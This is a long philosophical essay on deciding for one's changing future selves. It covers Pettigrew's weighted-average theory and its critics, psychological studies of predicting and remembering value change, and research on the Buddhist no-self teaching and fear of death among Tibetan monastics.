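Pettigrew also argues for averaging over other ways of combining the numbers. A good compromise should depart from each self's view no more than necessary. If two selves rate a life 4 and 10, a compromise of 12 is worse than one of 10, because it is further from both. Likewise, when the selves rate several lives, any set of compromise figures that is not a weighted average is further from every self's figures than some weighted average is. Arrow's theorem does not rule out averaging, because averaging uses the sizes of utilities and not just rankings.

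Sarah Moss suggested to Pettigrew that none of this is necessary, because if the woman cares what she will want as a parent, her present utilities could already reflect that. Pettigrew agrees that this would be right if utilities only summarised a person's overall preferences, but he takes them to measure how strongly she values things at a given time. On that view, the 4 measures how much she values parenthood now, and how much weight to give her later opinion as a parent is a further question.

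### Putting the selves on one scale

The one-third threshold depends on the scale used for the parent's utilities. If we double them to 20 and 4, they represent the same preferences, but parenthood now scores 4w + 20(1 − w), or 20 − 16w. It has the higher score whenever w is below three-quarters. Although nothing about the woman has changed, parenthood's score with equal weights rises from 7 to 12, so she should now have a child.

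Pettigrew compares utility to temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit represent equally well. Averaging 20 from a Celsius thermometer with 50 from a Fahrenheit one gives 35, which does not measure temperature on either scale. The scales differ in both their zero point and the size of a degree, and both kinds of difference matter for utilities too. Adding 5 to each of the parent's utilities also leaves her preferences unchanged but moves the threshold again.

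| Parent's utilities for parenthood and the child-free life | Score for parenthood | Parenthood wins if w is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 10 − 6w | 1/3 |
| 20 and 4 | 20 − 16w | 3/4 |
| 15 and 7 | 15 − 11w | 7/11 |

One simple remedy, giving every self's best outcome 1 and its worst outcome 0, cannot represent someone who comes to care less about everything. Pettigrew's unhappy parent rates parenthood 128 and the child-free life 120 before he adopts, and 12 and 8 afterwards. If these were the only outcomes, the rule would give parenthood 1 and the child-free life 0 both before and after, and the fall in his ratings would disappear.

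Pettigrew prefers a method he calls matching intervals. The person looks for a difference in value that matters to one self exactly as much as a second difference, possibly between unrelated things, matters to another. Suppose the woman judges that the difference between getting a promotion and missing it matters as much to her now as the difference between her child settling in at school and being miserable there would matter to her as a parent. If the first difference is 1 on her present scale and the second is 2 on her scale as a parent, which runs up to 20, she should halve the parent's numbers. This brings them back to 10 and 2, and the threshold back to one-third.

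Matching intervals gives the two selves' scales a common unit but not a common zero. Measuring from the point of indifference, as Bykvist suggests, could supply the zero. It is harder to explain how the woman can know that the two differences match, since she has never been a parent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objected in a 2022 review of the book that it assumes such comparisons are meaningful. The encyclopedia adds that research on how disabled people judge their own welfare suggests such comparisons are hard to make.

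But the woman may not need a precise comparison. With equal weights, parenthood beats the child-free life only if a parent would rate it above 12 on the woman's present scale, because (4 + 12) ÷ 2 = 8. If she is confident that the figure is between 8 and 11, she can decide against parenthood.

In 2015 Rachael Briggs proposed an alternative that also requires comparisons between selves. As the encyclopedia describes it, Briggs gives the preferences a person actually has during her life priority over those she would have had in another life, but doesn't favor her present preferences over her past or future ones. A woman who had a child would count what she wanted before and after the birth, and ignore what she would have gone on wanting if she had stayed child-free. This makes good sense in hindsight, but it is less clear how it helps her beforehand, because her choice will determine which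 preferences she actually has.

### Setting the weights

In his paper on nudges, Pettigrew says a person has some obligations when she chooses the weights. She should normally give every self some weight, because she is choosing for the whole person, which includes all of them. But she may give no weight to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent. For example, someone who now thinks eating meat is deeply wrong can ignore the past self who enjoyed it.

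Other selves may deserve extra weight because a decision will affect them more than the rest, or because they made sacrifices from which the present self benefits. Suppose a woman went without holidays for twenty years to save for a music school she meant to found. She has since lost interest in music and lives comfortably on the savings. On Pettigrew's view, she may owe significant weight to her younger self's plan. Blandine, the would-be musician who turned to physics, owes her earlier ambition much less if she gains nothing from what she gave up for it.

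Once a person has met these obligations, she may give more weight to selves who resemble her, or with whom she shares more memories and intentions, as Parfit thought reasonable. She may also divide the weight as equally as she can. The theory seems to allow the prospective parent to give her present self three-quarters of the weight because a parent's outlook seems so alien to her, and parenthood would then score 5.5. It also seems to allow her to give her later selves three-quarters because a child would affect them for fifty years, and parenthood would then score 8.5 and be the better option.

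Burri's main criticism of the book, in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), concerns the weights people may give their present and future selves. Pettigrew holds that rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1. In the published version of his case, Fernando wants his money to go to charity, but once retired he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew advises that Fernando may favour his present self, to whom he is more closely connected, and so commit the money to charity. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and knows that she will prefer charity once she retires. The same reasoning would have her commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable to give her retired self more weight, because its values are morally better.

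Pettigrew can accept this, since he doesn't claim to have listed every consideration that bears on the weights. But Burri argues that Fernanda then has to work out what to do largely on other grounds. The average is mainly a way to check whether a decision could have come from some acceptable set of weights.

Such a check can still rule out some choices. The unhappy parent should adopt only if 128w + 12(1 − w) is more than 120, which requires him to give his present self over 93% of the weight. That is hard to defend if he expects to be a parent for decades. The check helps the prospective parent less, because ordinary weights can favor either of her options. Burri still recommends the book and doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

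The weights may also change. After the birth, the woman will probably give a parent's values more weight than she does now. Pettigrew thinks she doesn't need to average her earlier and later weightings as well, because someone who chooses on behalf of other people has to consider what they want, but not how each of them would have divided the weight.

### Are later selves other people?

Paul's other objection in the 2022 review is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as third parties. The prospective parent wants to know how her own life should go, not how to be fair to a stranger, and part of what troubles her is that she herself will become someone with other values.

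Pettigrew accepts that his theory blurs the line between prudence and morality, but thinks ordinary judgements do too. When someone fails to save for old age, other people often call it selfish or callous, as if he had wronged somebody else. In an essay on autonomy, Pettigrew compares a person's selves to artisans who each make a different part of an elaborate clock, since the selves share a project and strangers don't.

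The formula doesn't depend on dividing a person into selves. Bricker averaged the utilities of one person over many years, and the woman could do the same while thinking of every year as equally her own. But she would lose some of Pettigrew's guidance about the weights. The idea that she owes something to a past self who made sacrifices comes from the ethics of dealing with other people, and if Paul is right, it is doubtful that anyone can owe herself such a debt.

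Someone who favours the selves they are closest to may also be open to exploitation when their values change. Arif Ahmed raised this kind of objection to Parfit, and Pettigrew discusses it at length. Suppose Fernando could join the charity scheme for £50 and leave it for another £50. He pays to join at forty and pays to leave at sixty-five, each time because he cares most about the values he has then. He ends up with his original pension and £100 less. Pettigrew denies that being exploitable in this way makes a person irrational. A salesman could exploit a club similarly by selling something to one treasurer and charging the next to take it back, even if neither treasurer made a mistake. The reply is convincing for two treasurers who disagree, but extending it to Fernando relies on the comparison between selves and separate people that Paul rejects.

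Bykvist's rule gives the earlier self no weight. It ignores the 4 that the woman gives parenthood now, which is the same as setting w at zero. A defender of the rule could say that a woman's life doesn't go worse because she once expected not to like it. Pettigrew would presumably answer as he does about Aneri. If her present values had no weight, she would have to give them up whenever she could be slightly more satisfied with others. He wants people to be free to give up their present values, but also to have some reason to keep them.

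### Nudges and autonomy

A government could pass Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges by giving people values that lead them to approve of the nudge later. Pettigrew uses the average to repair the test: a nudge is legitimate only if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after. For the unhappy parent, with three-quarters of the weight on his values at the time of choice, adopting scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99 and staying child-free scores 120, so a nudge towards adopting fails the test, which seems right.

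In Pettigrew's other example, a man now values the child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8. If he adopts, he will value parenthood at 128 and the child-free life at 4. With the same weights, adopting scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, while staying child-free scores 12. A nudge towards adoption passes beforehand, and it also passes afterwards if he then gives most weight to his values as a parent. Yet Pettigrew introduced this case as one where the nudge seems illegitimate.

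Pettigrew could reply that the man's own weights now support the nudge, so the government is helping him do what he would choose on balance. But the man has little room to set those weights differently, because adoption comes out ahead unless his present values get almost 97% of the weight. He finds nothing abhorrent in a parent's values, so he can hardly ignore them, and a very large later utility will outweigh nearly any attachment he has to his present life. The prospective parent is better protected because a parent's utility of 10 is only a little more than her 8. If her present values get three-quarters of the weight, parenthood averages 5.5 against 8 for remaining childless, so a nudge towards it fails.

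A government would also have to find out what weights people use. Pettigrew suggests it could learn something from what they say and from their past choices. A man who says he wouldn't recognise himself as a parent probably gives that future self little weight. Many people have never set any weights. For them, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if there were strong evidence that, both before and after it, they would set weights that favoured it. He admits that such evidence is hard to get.

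Suppose instead that the government nudges a man into parenthood when he has set no weights, but would have set them in favour of staying child-free. Many liberals hold that people are autonomous, meaning able to direct their own lives, if they endorse their aims on reflection, including how they came by them. The man endorses his new aims once he is a parent, so Pettigrew concludes that on this view the nudge does not violate his autonomy. He still thinks the nudge is wrong, because it gives a government power over its citizens' aims, as party political propaganda in schools does.

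This depends on when a person has to endorse his aims, which Pettigrew had left open in his 2021 essay. If he only has to endorse them while he has them, an addict who is content with his addiction counts as autonomous, but if he must also have endorsed them beforehand, many devoted parents do not. It is also unclear whether autonomy belongs to each self or to the whole person. When Fernando commits his pension to charity, he takes away an option that his retired self would have used. Pettigrew thinks Fernando might still count as autonomous as a whole person if he would largely endorse the course of his life, but Pettigrew offers no rule for cases where a self's autonomy conflicts with the whole person's.

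## How well people judge across a change, evidence from 2006 to 2026

To use Pettigrew's average, the prospective parent must know how much she values each life now and predict how much she would value each as a parent. If she has the child and later wonders whether she chose well, she must remember what she used to value. Psychologists have tested how well people make such predictions and how well they remember past feelings.

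### Mill's competent judges

An older proposal relies on people who don't need to predict anything because they have already experienced both options. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill held that if nearly everyone who has experienced two pleasures prefers one, it is the better pleasure, and if they disagree, the majority decides. He applied the same test to whole ways of living, arguing that a fool who thinks his life is better than Socrates's knows only his own side of the question, while Socrates knows both.

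Mill's test requires judges who have experienced both options, and strictly speaking, nobody qualifies for much of what a prospective parent wants to know. All parents were once childless, but a mother of fifty was childless only when she was young, so she can't compare parenthood and childlessness at fifty from experience. A childless woman of fifty can't either, because she has never been a parent.

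Mill also required judges to be equally able to appreciate and enjoy both pleasures. He had noticed that some people love poetry or philosophy when they are young and later settle for idle comfort. He thought they had lost the capacity for the higher pleasure before they chose the lower one, so their choice did not count against his view. *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul, 2019) points out that people seem content after a frontal lobotomy, but that this is no reason to have one. Mill's requirement could also disqualify these patients as judges. They have lived both with and without the operation, but it may have damaged their ability to appreciate their earlier life. If more ordinary changes have a similar effect, people who have lived through them would not qualify as judges either, and Mill's test would be hard to apply.

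### Predicting one's own change

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), nearly all recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In one study, 2,717 people rated how important ten values were to them, including success, security and pleasure. They then rated the same values either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years' time.

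The researchers compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds said they had changed since 30. The younger group consistently expected less change than the older group remembered. The gap in values was larger among young people but still clear among those over fifty. They found similar gaps for personality, in a sample of 7,519, and for things like favourite music and best friends, in a sample of 7,130.

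Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of change instead of data on actual change. This is only partly right, because the researchers also used data on 3,808 American adults who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the Americans' two tests was 0.52, where a higher number means less change. In the French sample, agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. Remembered change therefore closely matched actual change, and predicted change fell short of it. But the two samples came from different countries and took different tests, and the researchers did not make this check for values.

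The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg makes a subtler objection, which Berreby reports. A person can expect to change without expecting any particular change. Suppose each of five preferences has a 30% chance of changing within ten years. The best prediction for each is that it will stay the same, so a sensible person will predict no changes. On average, though, 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 of the preferences will change. She will seem to have underestimated how much she would change, even though she made no mistake. Similarly, someone who doesn't know whether she will come to care more or less about success may reasonably give her present rating as her prediction.

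Another of the studies largely avoids this objection. Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 people either how much they had changed "as a person" over the last ten years or how much they would change over the next ten, and found the same gap. But the study's measure of past change depends entirely on memory. Together, the results make it likely that people underestimate how much they will change, though probably by less than the studies measured.

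The researchers also asked 170 people about concert tickets. One group said they would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band in ten years. The other group said they would pay an average of $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago within the next week. The first group may have offered too much for a taste they would lose. But some of them may have expected ticket prices to rise, and some of the second group may have thought their old favourites were past their best.

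These studies are about ordinary change over a decade, and prospective parents usually expect a child to change them. They may still underestimate how much. Suppose the woman in our example predicts that she would rate parenthood 6 as a parent, when she would actually rate it 10. If she gives her later selves three-quarters of the weight in Pettigrew's average, parenthood scores 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 6 = 5.5 instead of 8.5. The child-free life scores 8, so her mistake would lead her to choose it over parenthood.

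### A day as a parent

Paul's argument assumes that people want to choose between lives based on what each would be like. In 2018 Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli challenged this by asking people how they would decide whether to have a child. *Evaluating Transformative Decisions* (Chituc, Paul and Crockett, 2021) repeated the study with 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40. Participants rated the importance of six considerations from 0 to 10, and the order of importance was the same as in the original study.

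| Consideration | Reuter and Messerli | Chituc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing it with a partner | 8.66 | 9.27 |
| Financial costs | 8.26 | 8.95 |
| Fit with life goals | 7.85 | 8.70 |
| What being a parent will feel like | 7.68 | 8.01 |
| Being happy to change in personality | 6.43 | 7.51 |
| Reading about pros and cons | 5.45 | 6.96 |

Reuter and Messerli concluded that what parenthood feels like often matters much less to people than Paul had assumed. Chituc and colleagues suspected an evaluability bias, which *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* defines as a tendency to weight a feature by how easy it is to evaluate. For example, someone may choose a tedious job at $70,000 over an interesting one at $60,000 because salaries are easier to compare than how interesting the jobs are. Prospective parents might likewise concentrate on costs because they can estimate them.

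To test this, the researchers asked participants to imagine a machine that would let them spend 24 hours as a parent in their own possible future and return with perfect memories of it. Of the 100 participants, 76 said they would go, and 91% of those would pay for the trip. The median price was $150, but a few very high offers, of up to $10 million, raised the average to $137,450. People who wanted children but weren't certain had the highest share willing to go, at 96%, compared with 47% of those very certain that they did not want children. Zoh, Paul and Crockett (2024) developed the same argument with new data in *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions*.

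Responses to the imaginary machine are good evidence that people care what parenthood is like. They are weaker evidence of a bias, because a rating of 8 out of 10 hardly suggests neglect, and the researchers did not show that people give this consideration more weight once they can evaluate it.

The machine would not settle the conflict between standpoints either. If the woman kept her present values for the day, she would learn how a parent's routine feels to someone who doesn't love the child. If she had a parent's values for the day, she would later remember a love she no longer felt, and would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

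### How far old knowledge helps

People often predict new experiences well by comparing them with familiar ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Samuel Zimmerman and Tomer Ullman (2020) in which people sort foods into categories within larger categories, and can also like or dislike novelty itself. Someone who has eaten green and red grapes can infer that her first yellow grape will taste much the same. If she had never seen any grape, she could still reason from other fruit. The further a new experience is from any familiar category, the less the model can predict about it. Zimmerman and Ullman admit that it would have difficulty with someone who exchanged one of her senses for another.

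Krishnamurthy's criticism of Paul left open how new an experience must be before a person can learn what it is like only by having it. In *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (2024), Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues proposed a way to measure this. They trained an artificial agent to pursue a goal in a simulated world, then changed what it could observe. They compared the time it took to adapt with the time taken by a similar agent whose knowledge they had scrambled. If the first agent adapts no faster, it is in effect learning from scratch, and the experience counts as an epistemic transformation.

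They demonstrated the idea with a world based on Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland*. An agent learned to navigate in two dimensions, then faced either a third dimension or a larger two-dimensional world. The total learning time doesn't matter on this measure. Learning what parenthood involves might take years, but parenthood would not be wholly new to a former babysitter who learned it much faster than someone who had never held a baby. The measure covers only learning. The researchers changed what the agent could observe but not its goal, so the simulation has no counterpart to a parent's new values.

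### How people choose, and how they feel about it later

*How people make life's biggest decisions* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2025) describes a 2024 paper by Shahar Hechtlinger and colleagues on decisions such as emigrating, divorcing or reporting a sexual assault. They used personal narratives, books, online forums and news articles to identify five features of such decisions: conflicting considerations, a change of self, uncertainty about how the result will feel, irreversibility and risk. The mix of these features varies from decision to decision.

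The paper is mainly conceptual, and it suggests simple strategies for each difficulty. A person can take small reversible steps, as Ullmann-Margalit also suggested, or learn from people who have already made the choice. If her values conflict, she can count the reasons for and against each option without weighing them. This last strategy requires her to know whether a reason counts for or against an option. The prospective parent would now count quiet evenings at home with a child as a reason against parenthood, but once she is a parent she might count them as a reason for it.

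*Simple Heuristics in the Real World*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports later studies in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Nigeria and the United States. People tended to use simple strategies for these decisions and were as satisfied with the results as people who had deliberated at length. But most people in the Western countries recommended complex strategies they had not used themselves.

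These findings suggest that people needn't feel guilty about using simple strategies to decide, but they don't show that such strategies lead to better choices. People may deliberate longer over harder decisions, and those who changed are judging by their new values. As Harman argued, a person can reasonably be glad of a choice she should not have made. *An investigation of big life decisions* (Camilleri, 2023), in which 658 people described and rated their ten biggest past and future decisions, has a similar problem.

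Zimmerman and Ullman also examined how much weight people give to their present values. They asked people to imagine choosing between two doors, with a fluffy puppy to pet behind one and a mild electric shock behind the other. About 71% would first press a button that made the puppy even more enjoyable for five minutes. In another group, only about 48% (31 of 64) would press a button that made the shock more enjoyable than the puppy. If people cared only about how much they would enjoy the next five minutes, nearly everyone in both groups would have pressed the button.

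The researchers could fit these answers with a weighted average like Pettigrew's that gives people's present utilities a weight of about 0.1. With that weight, the woman in our example would give parenthood a score of 10 − 6 × 0.1 = 9.4, and would have a child. But the average may hide disagreement between people, since the results would look the same if nine people in ten ignored their present values and the tenth considered only their own present values. People may also be much more protective of their values when the change is permanent.

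### Which changes make someone a different person

In another experiment, Zimmerman and Ullman asked people to imagine a device that could make them more intelligent but less happy, or happier but less intelligent. Of those who chose, 54 would change nothing, 30 would become happier and 23 would become more intelligent. On average, participants thought that losing intelligence would change who they were more than gaining it would.

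Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2014) compared a wider range of changes, asking whether someone would still be the same person after, for example, a brain injury or a pill had altered one part of his mind. Participants thought changes to his moral character made the most difference, more than losing his memories or his ability to recognise objects. This may help explain why readers sympathise with the wife of Parfit's young Russian, who lost his ideals but not his memories.

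According to Sarah Molouki and colleagues (2020), people are also less likely to see a change as a break if it fits their own theory of how they will develop. People generally expect to improve, so they tend to see improvement as less of a break than deterioration. A woman who has always expected to become a mother might therefore see motherhood as a continuation of herself, while the woman in our example would see it as a break.

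Bricker relied on the idea that a sharp enough change of preferences amounts to death. These findings are a reason to be careful with that idea. If people are more likely to call someone a different person when they think she has changed for the worse, then someone may also judge differently, before and after a change, whether she is still the same person. The woman may think now that parenthood would replace her with someone else, but think as a parent that it helped her grow up.

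### Patients and former patients

A colostomy is an opening that surgeons make in the abdomen so that waste can pass from the bowel into a bag. Some patients have one for life, and others later have it reversed. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) asked both groups to evaluate life with a colostomy. One way to measure this is to ask people how much of their remaining life they would give up to live without one. Someone who thinks eight years without a colostomy are as good as ten with one gives life with a colostomy a utility of 0.8.

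Former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did, and their ratings were close to those of people who had never had one. Both groups of patients know both lives, since current patients remember life before the operation and former patients remember life with the bag. Mill's test therefore has no good way to settle their disagreement. If the majority decided, the answer could depend on how many colostomies surgeons had reversed.

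The result also counts against the simple view that patients rate their condition higher than the public does because they know more about it, since former patients once had that knowledge too. Former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or they may remember accurately but now attach more importance to the colostomy's drawbacks. Or current patients may be making the best of something they can't change.

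The groups may also have differed from the start. People with a temporary colostomy have less time to get used to it, and those who disliked it most may have been the keenest to have it reversed. To rule this out, researchers would have to question the same patients before and after the reversal.

### What disabled people's ratings mean

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported in 1999 that more than half of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Outsiders usually expect much lower ratings, and researchers disagree about why.

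Some attribute the high ratings to adaptation. This can mean that people's feelings recover as the disability becomes familiar, which is a real benefit. It can also mean that they stop wanting what they can no longer have, like Elster's fox. Richard Lucas (2007) tested whether feelings recover, using surveys that followed people in Germany and Britain for years. On average, life satisfaction fell when people became disabled and recovered little afterwards. So emotional recovery is often incomplete, though part of the lasting fall may come from lost income or inaccessible workplaces rather than the impairment itself.

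The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that disabled people often know better than outsiders how good their lives are, because outsiders picture the loss and overlook the rest of the life, including goods that depend on the disability. She also objects that people who dismiss such testimony as adaptation to their circumstances usually assume that disability makes a life worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she has pointed out that society readily lets disabled people be seen as brave inspirations, but not as thriving people with unusual bodies. If so, some disabled people may rate their lives too low because they lack a better way to think about them.

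People may also use the scale differently. A man who says his life is "good" after a spinal injury may mean good considering what happened. If the colostomy results are in years of life, this explanation fits them less well than it fits verbal ratings, because a year is the same length for everyone. People may still differ, though, in how much a year is worth to them.

These explanations can each be true of different people, or of one person at different times. They also apply differently to people disabled since birth. A woman born deaf has not adapted to losing her hearing, because she never had it. Her report is good evidence of what her life is like, but neither she nor a hearing person can compare it with a hearing life from experience.

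### Bailey on what a change can take away

The colostomy study leaves open whether former patients have forgotten something. Bailey (*What must be lost*, 2023) argues that people often lose access to their earlier outlook, in two ways. She uses "sensibility" for a person's emotional orientation to the world, which makes some things look beautiful to them and others dull or horrible. As a child, Bailey adored frilly, gilded rococo art, but she now loves only symmetry and stark forms.

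A change of sensibility can weaken a person's knowledge of what her earlier experiences were like, because people partly reconstruct their memories and fill the gaps with their present attitudes. Bailey cites work by the psychologist Linda Levine and colleagues, who found that the more people's evaluations of something had changed, the less accurately they remembered how they once felt about it. People seldom forget whether a feeling was pleasant or unpleasant, but they do misremember how strong it was. A parent might therefore remember that she enjoyed her child-free life, but recall as a 5 what she would have rated an 8 at the time.

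The other loss can occur even if Bailey remembers the feeling perfectly. She can recall admiring Fragonard's painting *The Swing*, but she can't see it as beautiful any more. When she attends to the frills, they immediately strike her as awful, so she can't see them as wonderful. Even if she could suppress that reaction, she would still lack the taste that once made them delightful to her. She no longer finds her old admiration intelligible, in the sense that she can't see how the painting merited it.

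That seems to matter more when a person loses her feeling for something she still believes is valuable than when her old taste was a mistake. Someone who stopped responding to natural beauty might be happier in a time of environmental destruction, yet few people who love nature would want this change. Bailey accepts that nothing would be lost if things had value only because of a person's present feelings, but most people don't believe this about everything. They think their loved ones would be precious even if they stopped feeling that way about them.

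This undermines Paul's assumption that having had an experience equips a person to choose it again. On Paul's view, a vampire who had become human again would know enough to decide whether to become a vampire a second time. If Bailey is right, she might no longer be able to see what she had found so attractive about being one. A person could therefore face Paul's problem when returning to an old way of life as well as when choosing a new one.

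Mill's test has the same weakness. He wanted judges who could appreciate both lives, but someone whose values have changed may no longer appreciate the first. Mill's own example was someone who had lost the taste for poetry, but people may also lose the taste for simpler pleasures. A man who gives up parties for philosophy may forget what was good about parties. The chemists who stopped asking why metals are alike were in a similar position.

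Bailey's argument is probably strongest when one taste replaces another, as in her own case. In other changes, a person gains a value that outweighs the old one without losing her feeling for it. A tired parent, for example, can usually see exactly what was good about an evening with friends, but stays at home because the child now matters more. If she rates the child-free life 2 because she cares more about other things, and still sees its attractions, she is a more competent judge of it than if she can no longer imagine what she saw in it.

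### Diaries, memories and double lives

If the woman keeps a diary before she has a child, she can later check whether her weekends were as empty as she remembers. Bailey concedes that people keep some knowledge of past feelings even without a diary, because nostalgia would make little sense if they didn't. A diary could correct the errors Levine found in people's memory of how intense their feelings were.

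It helps less with lost intelligibility. An entry that reads "the best night of my life" records how she felt, but she may find it as puzzling as Bailey finds *The Swing*. Bailey argues that someone who accepts her former self's word that the painting deserves admiration still can't grasp why it does. She therefore can't make an authentic choice, in Paul's sense, to recover her old taste.

A person can have good evidence of a value that she can't grasp from the inside, though, as Dougherty and colleagues argued about new experiences. The parent can give her diary weight as testimony. This preserves part of Mill's test, but it leaves the person who has lived both lives with less of an advantage over everyone else, because her sister could read the same diary and also listen to her talk about being a parent.

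Bailey also mentions people who move between very different social worlds and keep a separate sensibility for each. Someone who works abroad and spends every summer in her home village may find different things funny, rude or beautiful in each place. Such people come closest to the judges Mill wanted. But living in both worlds is different from settling in one, so they may be poor guides to a choice that means giving one up.

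Nobody seems to have measured how common Bailey's losses are. Molly Crockett lists them as an open question in her April 2026 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and writes that researchers may have to follow people over time to capture lasting changes. As examples, she cites studies from 2006 and 2022 on psychedelics and large gatherings.

To study parenthood, researchers could ask childless people to rate life with and without children, and to predict how they would rate each later. Some years later, they could ask both those who had become parents and those who had not to rate the two lives again and recall their first ratings. The study would show how inaccurate each group's predictions and memories were. It would be harder to test whether the parents still understood why they had once rated the child-free life highly.

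## The meditative realisation of no-self, evidence from 1984 to 2026

The prospective parent assumes that she herself will live with the results of her choice. According to the Buddhist teaching of no-self, no lasting self exists behind the mental and bodily events that make up a life. Buddhists say that someone who fully realises this in meditation no longer craves things for herself or fears death. A beginner may think that she would lose the person the practice was supposed to benefit, but on the Buddhist account she would see afterwards that there had never been a self to lose.

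### Accepting the teaching and realising it

The philosopher Jay Garfield, in IAI's *Why There Is No Self*, calls the no-self teaching a middle way between saying that nobody is real and treating people as more solid than they are. Albahari (2014), in *Insight Knowledge of No Self in Buddhism*, describes the self that Buddhists reject as a lasting inner owner of thoughts and source of actions, separate from the rest of the world and uniquely important. Buddhists disagree about what is left once they reject it. Chadha and Nichols point out that the Buddha's early discourses treat mind and matter as different in kind. Their *Questioning the grounds for Buddhist Physicalism* discusses a 2025 book by Mark Siderits on whether a Buddhist could be a physicalist.

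Someone can accept the teaching of no-self without having realised it in meditation. *I Have This Feeling of Not Really Being Here* (Lindahl and Britton, 2019) describes a discourse in which the Buddha distinguishes two mistakes. One is the opinion that a person's body, feelings, perceptions, mental habits or consciousness are her self or belong to a self. The other is the more stubborn sense that "I am". To overcome this sense, a meditator observes each of these things in turn and sees that it is neither her nor hers.

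Albahari illustrates the difference with a cousin of Mary, the colour scientist in the black-and-white room. The cousin knows every fact about no-self, including how meditation changes the brain, but she trembles with fright when she goes on stage to lecture about it. Albahari thinks the cousin has two conflicting beliefs. On reflection she believes that there is no self, but her fear shows that she still acts and feels as if there were one to protect, like someone who knows that feathers are harmless but runs away from them.

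Realising no-self is supposed to change what a person wants because craving and the sense of self support each other. When she has a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, she starts to care whether it continues. She then thinks of it as happening to her, which strengthens her impression of being a self that can gain or lose, and this makes her care more about the next feeling. Meditators practise noticing feelings without reacting to them, which weakens both the craving and the sense of self. In early Buddhism, a person who completes this process is an arahant. She can still feel physical pain, but she no longer feels fear, a change Albahari compares to waking from a dream about a tiger. She also has great compassion without being attached to how things turn out.

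Buddhist writers agree that understanding no-self should reduce suffering, but *Self-related processing removal or revision* reports little consensus on how meditation brings this about.

### Parfit's glass tunnel

Parfit reached a similar view by argument. As a reductionist about persons, he thought that a person's survival consists only in connections between physical and mental events, such as memories and intentions, and that there is no further fact about whether some future person will be her. He wrote in 1984 that when he still believed in a further fact, his life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. When he changed his mind, the walls disappeared, and he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of others.

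Parfit (1995), in *The Unimportance of Identity*, explained how this affected his view of death. On his account, his death involves only the fact that, after a certain time, no experiences will be connected in certain ways to his present ones. Described that way, he wrote, "my death seems to disappear". He also thought that a reductionist view could weaken egoism and the regret that so much of one's life has gone by. In a passage that *So It Goes* quotes, he makes the same claim about the fear of distant death but not about the fear of near death.

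Parfit's change differs from becoming a vampire or a parent because he could examine the reasons for it beforehand. But those reasons support a claim about what persons are, and caring less about oneself is a further step. Someone who learns that her country consists only of its people, land and institutions may love it as much as before. She could likewise accept Parfit's description of death and be just as sorry that the experiences will stop.

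### Fear of death among Tibetan monastics

If beliefs about the self affect the fear of death, people who reject the self should fear death less. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this in *Death and the Self* (2018) with Tibetans in monasteries in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus around Varanasi, and Americans. They also asked 30 Buddhist scholars to answer as a good Buddhist should.

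The monastics firmly denied that the self persists. Participants rated how connected they were to the people they would be in a week, a year and five years, on a scale where 100 meant "exactly the same". The Americans averaged 79 and the monastics 6. Every monastic gave the five-year question a zero, and 95% of them said they coped with the prospect of death by thinking that no self stays the same anyway.

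The researchers then measured how much people feared the destruction of the self. In another task, participants imagined that they and a stranger would both die in six months, and that they had one dose of a medicine. The dose could extend the participant's life by six months, or the stranger's by anything from a month or less to more than five years.

| Group | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of the self's destruction (1–7) | Would keep the medicine in every case |
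|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34% |
| Christian Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 26% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31% |
| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | 1.53 | 2.23 | not asked |

The monastics feared the destruction of the self far more than any other group did, but they scored about the same as most groups on the full scale, which also covers other fears about death. They were also the least willing to give up the medicine to a stranger. They may have been more honest than the others, or thought a monastic's life does more good than a stranger's. Neither suggestion explains their greater fear very well.

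Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics had changed only some of their beliefs. Remembering their past still made them feel like the same person throughout this life, as when the Tibetan saint Milarepa describes his grief at finding his mother's bones. But the doctrine of no-self may have made them less confident that the same self continues into the next life. Death would then be the end of the only self they still felt they had. The monastics believed in an afterlife as much as other religious people did, so this explanation works only if they did not think of the next life as fully theirs.

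The survey can't show that monastic training caused the fear, because people who already worry about death may be more likely to enter a monastery. It also doesn't test the effects of meditation, since none of the participants were long-term meditators. Tibetan Buddhists hold that philosophy can remove only the learned belief in a self, and that removing the instinctive one takes prolonged meditation. Still, the results suggest that Parfit's relief is not the usual effect of accepting his conclusion. If Nichols and colleagues are right, someone who stops partway may be worse off than if she had never started, whether she judges by ordinary or Buddhist standards.

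### Meditators who lost their sense of self

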